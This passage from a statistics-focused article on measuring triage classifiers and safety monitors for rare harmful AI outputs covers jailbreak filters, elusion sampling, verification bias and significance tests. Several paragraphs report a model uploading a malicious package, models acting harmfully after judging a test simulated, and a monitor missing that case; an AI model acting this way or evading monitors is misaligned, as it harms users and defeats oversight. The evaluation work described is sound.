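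The gain was larger for answers that the model repeated in all eight further attempts. At the 20% budget, the probe caught 40% of the wrong answers in this group, compared with 23% for self-assessment. Wang considers these errors especially harmful because users see no sign of a mistake in the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe only matched the combination of output signals.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied three open models that solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The problems came from two datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). They compared a probe with the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked if its solution was correct. At a budget of 5%, the probe caught more errors for every model on both datasets, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

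| Model and dataset | Answers wrong | AUROC, probe / judge | Errors caught at 5%, probe / judge | Extra errors caught per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 / 0.848 | 48.7% / 26.3% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 / 0.873 | 40.2% / 30.8% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 / 0.697 | 22.7% / 12.0% | 19 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 / 0.822 | 25.4% / 20.0% | 10 |
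| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 / 0.848 | 17.0% / 15.7% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 / 0.696 | 10.1% / 8.0% | 10 |

The final column, calculated from the published results, is the most useful for judging what the probe is worth. Gemma's gain in recall on GSM8K is twice as large as Llama's, but Llama made more errors, so its probe caught more additional errors with the same number of reviews. In the bottom row, the probe had no room for improvement, because when half of the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% can catch at most about 10% of the errors.

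The results for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K resemble the choice between A and B. The probe's AUROC was slightly lower than the judge's, though within the margin of error. In 66 reviews, the probe caught about 43 errors, compared with 33 for the judge. Its advantage had faded by the time the review budget reached 20%.

Gulati and Wunder also tested giving the selected problems five further attempts and a majority vote instead of sending them to a person. Applying this to every problem repaired 120 of Llama's answers but made 28 correct ones wrong. The best ranking for this purpose would therefore use the expected change in correctness rather than the probability of error. This supports the case for repairability with actual repairs by a model, but only on school mathematics.

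The probes need labelled examples from the task they are used on. When Gulati and Wunder trained probes on one dataset and used them on the other, the probes did worse than the judge in five of six cases. The model settings changed along with the dataset, so the cause is unclear.

Drug chemists have set the evaluation budget by the capacity of their equipment. In *One size does not fit all*, Wellnitz, Jain and colleagues (2025) counted the active compounds among the top 128, because one laboratory plate can test 128 compounds at 11 concentrations each. They trained models on five large screening datasets, either keeping the natural shortage of active compounds or discarding enough inactive ones to make the classes equal. The test sets always kept the natural mix of between 24 and 168 inactive compounds for each active one.

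| Dataset | Hits in top 128, balanced training | Hits in top 128, natural mix | Balanced accuracy, balanced / natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485314 | 57.9 | 90.2 | 0.80 / 0.60 |
| 485341 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 0.69 / 0.50 |
| 504466 | 54.7 | 91.1 | 0.83 / 0.60 |
| 624202 | 19.6 | 40.3 | 0.80 / 0.51 |
| 651820 | 63.4 | 99.1 | 0.78 / 0.58 |

The abstract reports an improvement in hit rate of 30% or more, but these counts imply at least 56%. Balanced accuracy was higher for the worse model every time. For dataset 485341, training on the natural mix reduced the number of tests per hit from about 22 to 11, which would halve the cost per hit. Wellnitz and colleagues suggest that balanced training does worse because its data contain a much higher share of active compounds than the model will encounter in screening. Developers of triage classifiers often have the same choice when assembling training data,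 and the hit rate at the review budget is the right measure for deciding.

### Filtering in two stages

A model that is too expensive to run on every output can help if a cheaper one first removes most of the pool. Suppose classifier B passes its top 5,000 outputs, 95 of them harmful, to a stronger model that costs $0.10 per output. This adds $500, the price of ten expert reviews. If the stronger model ranks 80 of the 95 in its top 500, having experts review those 500 nets $134,500 at $2,000 per harmful output found, compared with $95,000 for A. Running the stronger model on the whole pool would cost another $9,500 and could recover at most the five harmful outputs that B missed, worth $10,000.

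*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that protects a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier version.

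This system blocks outputs instead of selecting them for experts, so a flag means a refusal. If each flag went to an expert instead, the review load per 100,000 outputs would be:

| System | Flag rate | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Reviews | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper's figure | 0.38% | not given | 380 | $19,000 |
| Last generation, as measured in the new paper | 0.073% | 100 | 73 | $3,650 |
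| Single large classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 38 | $1,900 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 36 | $1,800 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 50 | $2,500 |

A team with 500 reviews could read every flag from about 132,000 outputs at a flag rate of 0.38%, or from a million at 0.05%. Two-stage filtering does not explain most of that drop in the flag rate. In the new paper's comparison, the previous generation already had a flag rate of 0.073%, and the single large classifier flagged about as much as the two-stage version without a probe. The second stage mainly saved computing. Without it, experts would have to review the first stage's 5,500 flags, at a cost of $275,000.

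The first stage can still use most of the compute because it runs on every exchange. In the version without a probe, the first model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it accounted for about 77% of the total because the second saw only about 10% of the traffic. The final system uses less compute because its probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed.

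A low flag rate is more clearly an advantage for blocking than for triage. If 0.1% of the outputs in a pool are harmful, a system that flags 0.05% of the pool can catch at most half of them. It would also use only 50 of the 500 reviews budgeted in the running example, so an operator using it for triage should lower the threshold until the next review is no longer worth its cost.

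## How should the test be built when harmful outputs are rare?

To measure recall, an evaluator needs harmful outputs that someone identified without the classifier's help. A random sample of deployment traffic could supply these, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, experts would have to label about 100,000 outputs to find 100 harmful ones, which would cost $5 million at $50 a review.

Lawyers have a milder form of the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. According to *Evaluate Classifier*, the documentation for Reveal's legal review program, subject experts check the classifier by coding a sample of documents by hand, called a control set. The program calculates a recommended size for this set from the minimum recall, the confidence level, the margin of error and a preliminary estimate of richness, the lawyers' word for prevalence. By the usual formula,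 estimating a recall of 60% to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 92 relevant documents. The control set would therefore need about 920 documents if 10% of the files are relevant, and about 92,000 if 0.1% are.

### Synthetic and red-team cases

The cheapest alternative is to produce harmful outputs on purpose. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can try to get harmful answers out of the model, or another model can write transcripts that contain harmful actions. The evaluator can estimate recall from a few hundred such cases and the false-positive rate from a random sample of ordinary traffic, then calculate a hit rate for any prevalence. The prevalence has to be estimated from other data, because the evaluator chose how many harmful cases to make.

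The recall applies only to the kinds of harm in the test, and even a close copy of a real case can differ from it in important ways. Anthropic (2026) recreated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In the copy, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so a few dozen runs would supply plenty of harmful transcripts. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A classifier could score well on such transcripts by detecting that statement and still miss an attack by a model that knows its target is real.

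Evaluators can also replay real incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded transcripts. Its new offline monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught all the incidents except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Three or four cases are far too few to estimate recall, but this miss exposed a weakness that hundreds of synthetic attacks might not have revealed.

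### Enriched test sets

A team that has been reviewing outputs for some time can collect harmful ones from past reviews, user complaints and investigations, and mix them with a random sample of harmless traffic. Harmful outputs will be far more common in this test set than in deployment, so the evaluator weights each case by the number of deployment outputs it represents.

Suppose the test has 100 harmful and 900 harmless outputs. In a pool like the running example's, each harmful case stands for one output and each harmless case for 99,900 / 900 = 111. If a classifier selects 60 of the harmful cases and four of the harmless ones, the evaluator should expect 60 hits and 444 false alarms in deployment, a hit rate of about 12%. This estimate is correct for classifier A, but it depends heavily on the four harmless cases selected in the test. With three the hit rate would be about 15%, and with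 five it would be about 10%. To make the estimate less sensitive to a single false alarm, the evaluator needs to add harmless cases rather than harmful ones.

Reweighting corrects the proportions of harmful and harmless outputs, but it doesn't correct for how the team learned of the harmful ones, which is usually the larger problem.

### Verification bias

In normal operation, experts label only the outputs the classifier selects. These labels give an accurate hit rate, because every selected output has a verdict, but they can overstate recall. After 500 reviews with classifier A, the team has found 60 harmful outputs. A selected all of them, so recall calculated from the labelled outputs alone is 100%. True recall is 60%, because another 40 harmful outputs ranked too low to be reviewed.

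Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors perform the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, mostly on patients who screened positive. When an ill patient screens negative, the error is therefore rarely recorded.

A few labels from other sources can make the bias harder to notice. Suppose user complaints reveal five of A's 40 misses. The team now knows of 65 harmful outputs and calculates a recall of 60 / 65 = 92%, which looks plausible but is 32 points too high. Complaints tend to be a poor guide to what a classifier misses, since a user who wanted the harmful output has no reason to complain. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, the amount of violating content that users saw correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and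 LLM Labeling*).

Verification bias also favors whichever classifier is already in use. If the 60 harmful outputs that A found become the test set for a possible replacement, A scores 100% because it found all of them. If B's top 500 contains 20 of those 60, B scores 33%, and the ten harmful outputs that only B found don't count. A team that chose new classifiers this way would favor those that find the same outputs as the old one.

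### Sampling the outputs that nobody read

The remedy is to label a random sample of the unselected outputs. Legal document reviewers call this an elusion test because it is used to find relevant documents that eluded the search.

In the running example, suppose experts label a random sample of 2,500 of the 99,500 outputs that A did not select. Each sampled output then represents 39.8 outputs (99,500 / 2,500). The evaluator multiplies the number of harmful outputs in the sample by 39.8 to estimate how many A missed, then divides the 60 known hits by the sum of those hits and the estimated misses to estimate A's recall.

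| Harmful outputs in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | Largest number missed that the result allows (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% | 119 |
| 1 | 37% | 40 | 60% | 189 |
| 2 | 18% | 80 | 43% | 251 |
| 3 | 6% | 119 | 33% | 309 |

The sample takes five times as much work as the reviews it is meant to check, yet finding one harmful output in it lowers the recall estimate from 100% to 60%, and finding a second lowers it to 43%. A sample with no harmful outputs is about as likely as a sample with one. Even then, by the rule of three, A could still have missed up to about 119 harmful outputs, which would make its recall as low as 33%.

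A sample of the same size is much more useful to lawyers because relevant documents are more common. If 10,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and lawyers find 6,000 of them by reviewing 10,000 documents, a sample of 2,500 from the rest will include about 111 relevant ones, enough to estimate the 60% recall to within about five percentage points. Experts would have to read about 25,000 outputs to find even ten of A's 40 misses, and their estimate of recall would still typically be off by six or seven points.

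A team with two classifiers can get a rough estimate of recall without reading any unselected outputs. The method is the same one ecologists use to estimate a fish population, when they mark and release one catch and count the marked fish in the next. If classifier A finds 60 harmful outputs, classifier B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 20 = 90 and A's estimated recall is 60 / 90, or 67%. The method assumes that the two classifiers find harmful outputs independently of each other. Classifiers with similar training data tend to find and miss the same outputs, which makes the estimated total too small and the estimated recall too high. If 25 outputs were on both lists instead of 20, A's estimated recall would be 83%.

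### Putting the labels where they tell most

An evaluator can get more information from 2,500 labels by using stratified sampling, which divides the unread outputs into bands by score and samples some bands more heavily. Each harmful output found counts as the number of outputs in its band divided by the number labelled there, so the heavier sampling does not bias the estimated total number of harmful outputs.

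The most precise estimate comes from giving each band a number of labels proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the band that is harmful. The square root is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Where nearly every output is harmless, another label will almost certainly be "harmless" and barely change the estimate, and the same holds where nearly every output is harmful. The verdict is most in doubt at middle scores. In triage, experts have already read the top of the list, and p is rarely near one half below it, so the band just under the cut-off should get the extra labels.

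Here is the best way to divide 2,500 labels for the two classifiers. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and the true number of missed outputs.

| | Labels in positions 501 to 5,000 | Labels in positions 5,001 to 100,000 | Harmful outputs missed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple random sample | about 113 | about 2,387 | 40 | 39 |
| A, best division | 280 | 2,220 | 40 | 37 |
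| B, simple random sample | about 113 | about 2,387 | 70 | 52 |
| B, best division | 1,100 | 1,400 | 70 | 23 |

Stratifying more than halves the error for B, because 65 of the 70 outputs that B misses are in the band just below the cut-off. It barely helps with A, because 30 of A's 40 misses are ranked far below the cut-off, where they are as hard to find as before. The method works well only as far as the classifier's scores are still informative below the cut-off. An evaluator also has to guess p for each band beforehand, from earlier reviews or a small pilot sample.

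Every band needs some labels, including the bottom one, because the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the classifier behaves like A or like B. If the evaluator spent all 2,500 labels on positions 501 to 5,000, they would estimate ten misses for A and a recall of 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Skipping the bottom band would do little harm for B, where the estimated recall would be about 32% instead of 30%.

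Sampling the lower band thinly also makes the recall estimate unstable. With 1,400 labels there, each harmful output found represents about 68 in the band. In most samples for B, the experts find about 16 harmful outputs in the upper band and none in the lower, which gives an estimated recall of about 31%. In about 7% of samples they find one in the lower band, which lowers the estimate to 18%.

Importance sampling drops the bands and gives every output its own probability of selection. If output i has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, a harmful output counts as 1 / πᵢ:

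estimated number of harmful outputs = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the expert finds output i harmful and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the sample. An output with a probability of 0.5 counts as two and one with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100. On average the result is correct, because a harmful output contributes 1 / πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. This holds however bad the scores are, so long as the evaluator knows each probability and none of them is zero.

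To estimate recall, the evaluator divides the total weight of the harmful outputs that the classifier selected by the total weight of all harmful outputs in the sample. The evaluator can therefore use one sample to estimate recall at any cut-off, both for this classifier and for a second one that was not used to draw the sample.

### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Dobi and colleagues built such a system and have run it daily for over a year. It measures the share of views that went to content violating a given policy, so an image that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody opened. An item with C views and a risk score of s gets the sampling weight

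w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and ε is a small number that leaves even the lowest-scoring item some chance of selection. Items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is roughly views multiplied by risk.

To draw the sample, the program takes a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U) / w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are therefore more likely to be selected. The estimate then divides each item's views by its probability of selection. With these settings, a labelled item with a risk score of 0.02 counts 40 times as much as one with a score of 0.8, which cancels out the oversampling of risky items.

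In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone. Pinterest does not publish the prevalence itself, so Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10,000 labels and 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the rules. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Such a steep weighting nearly excludes low-scoring items, and any that do enter the sample get so much weight that they dominate the estimate. The 10,000 labels were then about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

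The estimate can also stay accurate on average when the scores get worse. When the simulation weakened the link between score and violation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift.

A language model labels the sample, following a policy description that Pinterest's policy experts have reviewed. Before a new measurement goes live, its results must agree, within set limits, with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on fresh sets of expert-labelled items. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%, both in relative terms. These figures compare the model with ordinary reviewers and do not give its error rate. Pinterest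 keeps the quality of its models on each policy confidential.

Dobi and colleagues put the cost per thousand labels about 95% below that of human review, and typical settings use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. The upper figure is enough to label the whole random sample from the start of this section every day. But experts are still needed, because a labeller that wrongly flags even 0.1% of harmless items would roughly double the estimated prevalence when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

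A triage team could use the design with few changes. It would probably set ν to 0, so that each output counts once, and have experts check every output the language model labels harmful and a sample of those it labels harmless.

### A scan that found nothing

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, states that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the same numbers.

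To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human turn from the period and flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the results were as follows:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
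| Other | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful ends. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account, also reports that staff read 62 conversations from outside red-teaming and found no misuse that would have helped an attacker.

The hit rate was therefore zero. How much misuse this rules out depends on the scan's recall, which The Next Web doesn't report. If the scan catches each case of misuse independently with probability R, it misses all M cases with probability (1 − R)^M. The table shows the largest M for which that probability is at least 5%, assuming staff would recognize misuse when they read it.

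| Recall of the scan | Cases of misuse compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even at a recall of 1%, the result would put the upper limit on misuse at about two cases per million exchanges. This is good evidence that misuse was rare but much weaker evidence that there was none, and with biological weapons even one case may matter. The limit also doesn't cover any kind of misuse that the scan misses entirely. A patient attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, and if recall on those is zero, finding nothing sets no limit on how many there were. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and that argument does not depend on the scan's recall.

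The red-team transcripts deserved more attention than they got. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have gotten a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have asked dangerous questions as part of the work. Reviewers found nothing in 30 of the 378 transcripts, but there could still have been about 34 problematic ones among the other 348, which would have taken a few days to read.

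The same transcripts could also have helped measure recall. If the red team kept records of its biological exercises, Anthropic could count how many of them the scan flagged. If the scan flagged 378 out of 500 (the 500 is invented), recall on red-team attacks would be about 76%. Recall might be lower for attackers who were trying to avoid attention.

A random sample of the unflagged traffic would have been nearly useless. Even if reviewers found no misuse in 3,000 exchanges, up to 0.1% of the total, or 133,000 exchanges, could still be misuse. Reviewers would learn far more by labeling the transcripts that Sonnet 5 rated suspicious but not high risk, plus a small random sample of the rest.

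Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for unauthorized access to real systems had a small check of this kind, because it found all four incidents the company already knew about. But a search with a recall of only 47% would find all four 5% of the time. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like, and unfamiliar kinds of incidents might be harder to catch.

### Dividing the data and testing on live traffic

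Whatever the source of the labels, the test data should be from a later period than the training data. Harmful use comes in waves, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads online and hundreds of people paste in the same text. If an evaluator splits the data at random, copies of that text end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier gets credit for recognizing text it has already seen. An evaluator who trains on outputs up to June and tests on those from July gets a lower score, but one that better reflects deployment, where the classifier will face new jailbreaks.

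For a similar reason, one account's outputs should all go in either the training data or the test. Suppose a test contains 40 harmful outputs, 20 of them from a user whose other outputs were in the training data. The classifier catches 19 of those 20 but only eight of the 20 from new users. Overall recall is 68%, but recall on new users, the ones it needs to catch, is 40%. Variations on one synthetic attack should also stay together, since ten of them are closer to one case than to ten.

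Before anyone relies on the classifier, it should score every output in live traffic while the operator stores the scores and nobody acts on them. This trial lets the operator count how many outputs exceed the planned threshold in an ordinary week and test the classifier on harmless outputs from actual use. Experts can label a sample using the weighted method above, which avoids verification bias because the labels aren't limited to the highest-scoring outputs, as they are in normal operation. The operator can also compare two classifiers by running both on the same traffic.

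A silent trial depends on logs of the flagged traffic. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, a setting meant for internal use turned off blocking, as a silent trial would, but it also turned off the recording of flagged traffic, and the gap lasted eleven months. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending a few known harmful test prompts through every route into the system and checking that each reaches the review list. This also tests the later filters.

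The estimates stop being valid when the model or its users change. A new model may write harmful answers in a different style, and a new product may bring in users whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, Dobi and colleagues run the old and new scores together and check that both lead to the same prevalence. They fix the version of the labelling model where they can and retest it on expert-labelled items when it changes, because recall differed by ten points or more between individual models.

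A triage team could also set aside part of every review budget for outputs below the cut-off, but when harm is this rare, the labels add up too slowly to keep the estimate of recall current. If the team used 50 of its 500 reviews this way, A would find 54 harmful outputs instead of 60. If the budget is weekly, collecting 2,500 labels would take 50 weeks, and the model would probably have changed by then. Even if A began to miss all 100 harmful outputs, about 95% of weekly samples of 50 would contain none of them. The team would notice that failure sooner from the review list, because the hits would stop.

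## How sure can one be that one classifier beats another?

In the running example, A finds 60 of the 100 harmful outputs and B finds 30. With a different 100 harmful outputs the counts would differ, so part of A's lead could be luck. The typical size of that luck, the standard error of recall, is roughly

√(R(1 − R) / H),

where R is recall and H is the number of harmful outputs. For A it is 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for A's recall runs from about 50% to 70%. Dividing by the review fraction gives the interval for lift, about 101 to 139.

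The formula does not include the size of the pool. A pool of a million outputs with 100 harmful ones would give an interval of the same width, while a pool of 100,000 with only ten harmful ones would give one from about 30% to 90%. Harmless outputs help to locate the cut-off, but 100,000 outputs are already enough to locate it well.

### McNemar's test

Both classifiers scored the same harmful outputs, so the evidence about which is better comes from the outputs that only one of them caught. Suppose that 20 harmful outputs are on both review lists:

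| | B caught | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caught | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A missed | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If A and B were equally good, each of the 50 outputs that only one of them caught would be as likely to be A's as B's, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test compares the actual split with that expectation:

z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2.

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Equally good classifiers would produce a z beyond 4.2 only about twice in 100,000 tests. The value of z depends on how many catches the two classifiers share. If all 30 of B's catches were also A's, z would be 5.5, and if they shared none, it would be 3.2.

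Now suppose there are only ten harmful outputs, of which A catches six, B catches three and both catch two. Recall and lift are the same as before, but z = (4 − 1) / √5 ≈ 1.3, so the difference between A and B is not significant.

The normal approximation behind z is rough with so few cases, but an evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Five tosses split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time. This exact test is too cautious, so statisticians often prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 15.6%) and gives about 22%.

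*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The mid-p test never exceeded that rate. The exact test averaged only 2%, which reduces its power to detect real differences. The z version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to mid-p when the two classifiers disagree on fewer than 20 items.

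Even the better test often misses a real difference when there are few harmful outputs. If A's true recall is 60% and B's is 30%, with the same overlap, the test would detect the difference only about 19% of the time with ten harmful outputs.

### Two correlations in a ranked list

McNemar's test assumes a fixed cut-off, but in practice the evaluator sets it from the data, as the score of the 500th-ranked output. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, point out that simple binomial intervals ignore two correlations: one within each classifier, because the cut-off depends on every score in the pool, and one between classifiers, because both rank the same items.

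For the first they use a result by Jiang and Zhao. If N is the size of the pool, π the prevalence, r the review fraction and Λ the hit rate exactly at the cut-off, the variance of estimated recall is

[R(1 − R) / (Nπ)] × [1 − 2Λ + Λ²r(1 − r) / (πR(1 − R))].

The first bracket is the ordinary binomial variance, where Nπ is the number of harmful outputs. The second bracket corrects this variance for a cut-off that varies with the sample. When a sample happens to contain many high-scoring harmful outputs, they push the cut-off up and some of them fall below it. This partly offsets the chance excess and gives the term −2Λ. The last term adds the variance from the random movement of the cut-off.

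The correction is small when few outputs near the cut-off are harmful. In the example, A's hit rate drops from 12% to 0.2% at position 500, and any value of Λ in that range changes the standard error by at most 3%.

The variance of the difference between two classifiers' recalls is the sum of the two recalls' variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance grows with the number of harmful outputs that both classifiers catch. Ash and Hughes-Oliver derived a test that handles both correlations, called EmProc, and compared it with three other tests on simulated libraries of 150,000 compounds, 0.2% of them active. They ran each simulation 10,000 times, with the two methods' scores correlated either weakly (0.1) or strongly (0.9).

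| Test | Allows for the estimated cut-off | Allows for shared items | Power in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmProc | Yes | Yes | Highest overall |
| IndJZ | Yes | No | Similar to EmProc at 0.1, lower at 0.9 |
| CorrBinom | No | Yes | Noticeably lower |
| McNemar | No | Yes | Noticeably lower |

All four kept false alarms near 5%, so the simpler tests are safe to use, but they miss more real differences. For confidence intervals, Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend adding one to the number of items that only the first method caught and one to the number that only the second caught, because unadjusted intervals are too narrow when the review list is short. With this adjustment, the simple paired interval for A's lead over B runs from 17 to 42 percentage points with 100 harmful outputs, and from −16 to 66 with ten.

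### The PPARγ comparison

Ash and Hughes-Oliver then returned to their PPARγ example. They plotted five scoring methods, three docking programs and two consensus scores, and formally tested three of them. These are the EmProc results:

| Comparison | Extra actives in top 32 | Adjusted p-value | Extra actives in top 321 | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus against Surflex-dock | −1 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.06 |
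| Consensus against ICM | 7 | 0.07 | 26 | below 0.001 |
| Surflex-dock against ICM | 8 | 0.06 | 21 | below 0.001 |

They also tested the top three compounds, where no two methods differed by more than one active compound. The p-values were adjusted for all nine tests to limit the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Five of the nine differences were significant at the 5% level before adjustment, but only the two large ones in the top 321 were still significant afterwards. The 85 active compounds were too few to confirm even a lead of eight at the depth that matters most to chemists.

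The results also depended on the choice of test. In the comparison of the consensus with Surflex-dock in the top 321, ignoring the shared compounds raised the standard error from 2.5 to 6.1 percentage points and the unadjusted p-value from 0.02 to 0.33. In the comparison of Surflex-dock with ICM in the top 32, McNemar's test gave a standard error of 6.1 percentage points and EmProc gave 4.3.

### Testing early-recognition scores

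The tests so far compare recall at a cut-off. Zhao and colleagues, who simulated random rankings to find what BEDROC score beats chance, also proposed a permutation test that works for any score. Two methods each give every active compound a rank. A program randomly swaps or keeps each compound's two ranks, then recalculates the difference between the methods' scores. If the methods are equally good, the real difference should look like a typical difference from these shuffles.

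In their example, two methods ranked ten active compounds in a list of 749. They scored each method by summing the logarithms of the active compounds' ranks, where lower is better, and the first method was ahead by 17.45. Its lead was at least as large in 78 of 2,000 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 0.039. This is a one-sided test of whether the first method is better. An evaluator with no prior reason to favour either method should double the p-value to about 0.08, which is no longer significant.

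Zhao and colleagues don't name a single best value of α for BEDROC. They advise weighing early recognition against statistical power because of the seesaw effect, and they add that a small α makes the score resemble AUROC. The running example shows both effects. The table gives the difference between A's and B's BEDROC scores in standard errors, assuming that the two classifiers rank harmful outputs independently (an overlap of 20 is close to the 18 expected by chance).

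| α | A's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 3.7 |
| 322 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |

The values suggested by the review budget, 200 and 322, also separate the classifiers best, but the plain count of harmful outputs found in 500 reviews separates them more clearly than any of these scores.

### Bootstrapping

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula, by treating the test set as if it were the whole population and drawing new test sets from it. For the running example, a program would:

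1. draw 100 outputs at random from the 100 harmful ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. draw 99,900 from the harmless ones in the same way;
3. find each classifier's new cut-off at position 500 and calculate the difference in recall;
4. repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

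Both classifiers must score the same drawn outputs, which preserves the correlation between them. Recalculating the cut-off for each new sample accounts for the correlation within each classifier. Drawing harmful and harmless outputs separately keeps the number of harmful ones at 100. Drawing from the whole pool at once would make that number vary between about 80 and 120, even if the evaluator chose it when assembling the test. Drawing from the whole pool is appropriate when the test is a random sample of traffic and the evaluator wants an interval for the hit rate, because the number of harmful outputs is then uncertain too.

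The bootstrap fails when a classifier catches every harmful output in the test. If it finds all ten in a small test, it will probably find them all in every redrawn set, so the interval will have no width. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%.

When outputs from one account or conversation resemble each other, as they often do, the program should draw whole accounts or conversations. Suppose the 100 harmful outputs come from 20 accounts with five each, and each classifier catches either all five or none. A catches 12 accounts and B catches six, including four that both catch. McNemar's test on accounts gives z = (8 − 2) / √10 ≈ 1.9, so A's lead is no longer significant. To keep the two groups separate, the program can draw first from the accounts with at least one harmful output and then from the rest.

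*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters when items are related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Tied scores

Ties at the cut-off need a rule that does not depend on the order of cases in the file. If the evaluator lists the harmful cases first and the sorting program leaves ties in their original order, every harmful case ranks ahead of the harmless ones with the same score.

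Ash and Hughes-Oliver count only compounds that score strictly above the cut-off, which removes this advantage but can exclude a large group of tied compounds. If 2,000 outputs share the top score and the budget is 500, their rule selects none and recall is zero. For triage, it makes more sense to assume the experts read a random quarter of the group. If 80 of the 2,000 are harmful, they would find 20 on average, typically give or take four.

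### Why the cut-off comes first

Classifier A leads at 500 reviews, with a z of 4.2. At 5,000 reviews, B has found 95 harmful outputs and A has found 70, so B leads with a z of at least 4.2, however many of these outputs both found. An evaluator who picked the cut-off after seeing the results could therefore present either classifier as the clear winner.

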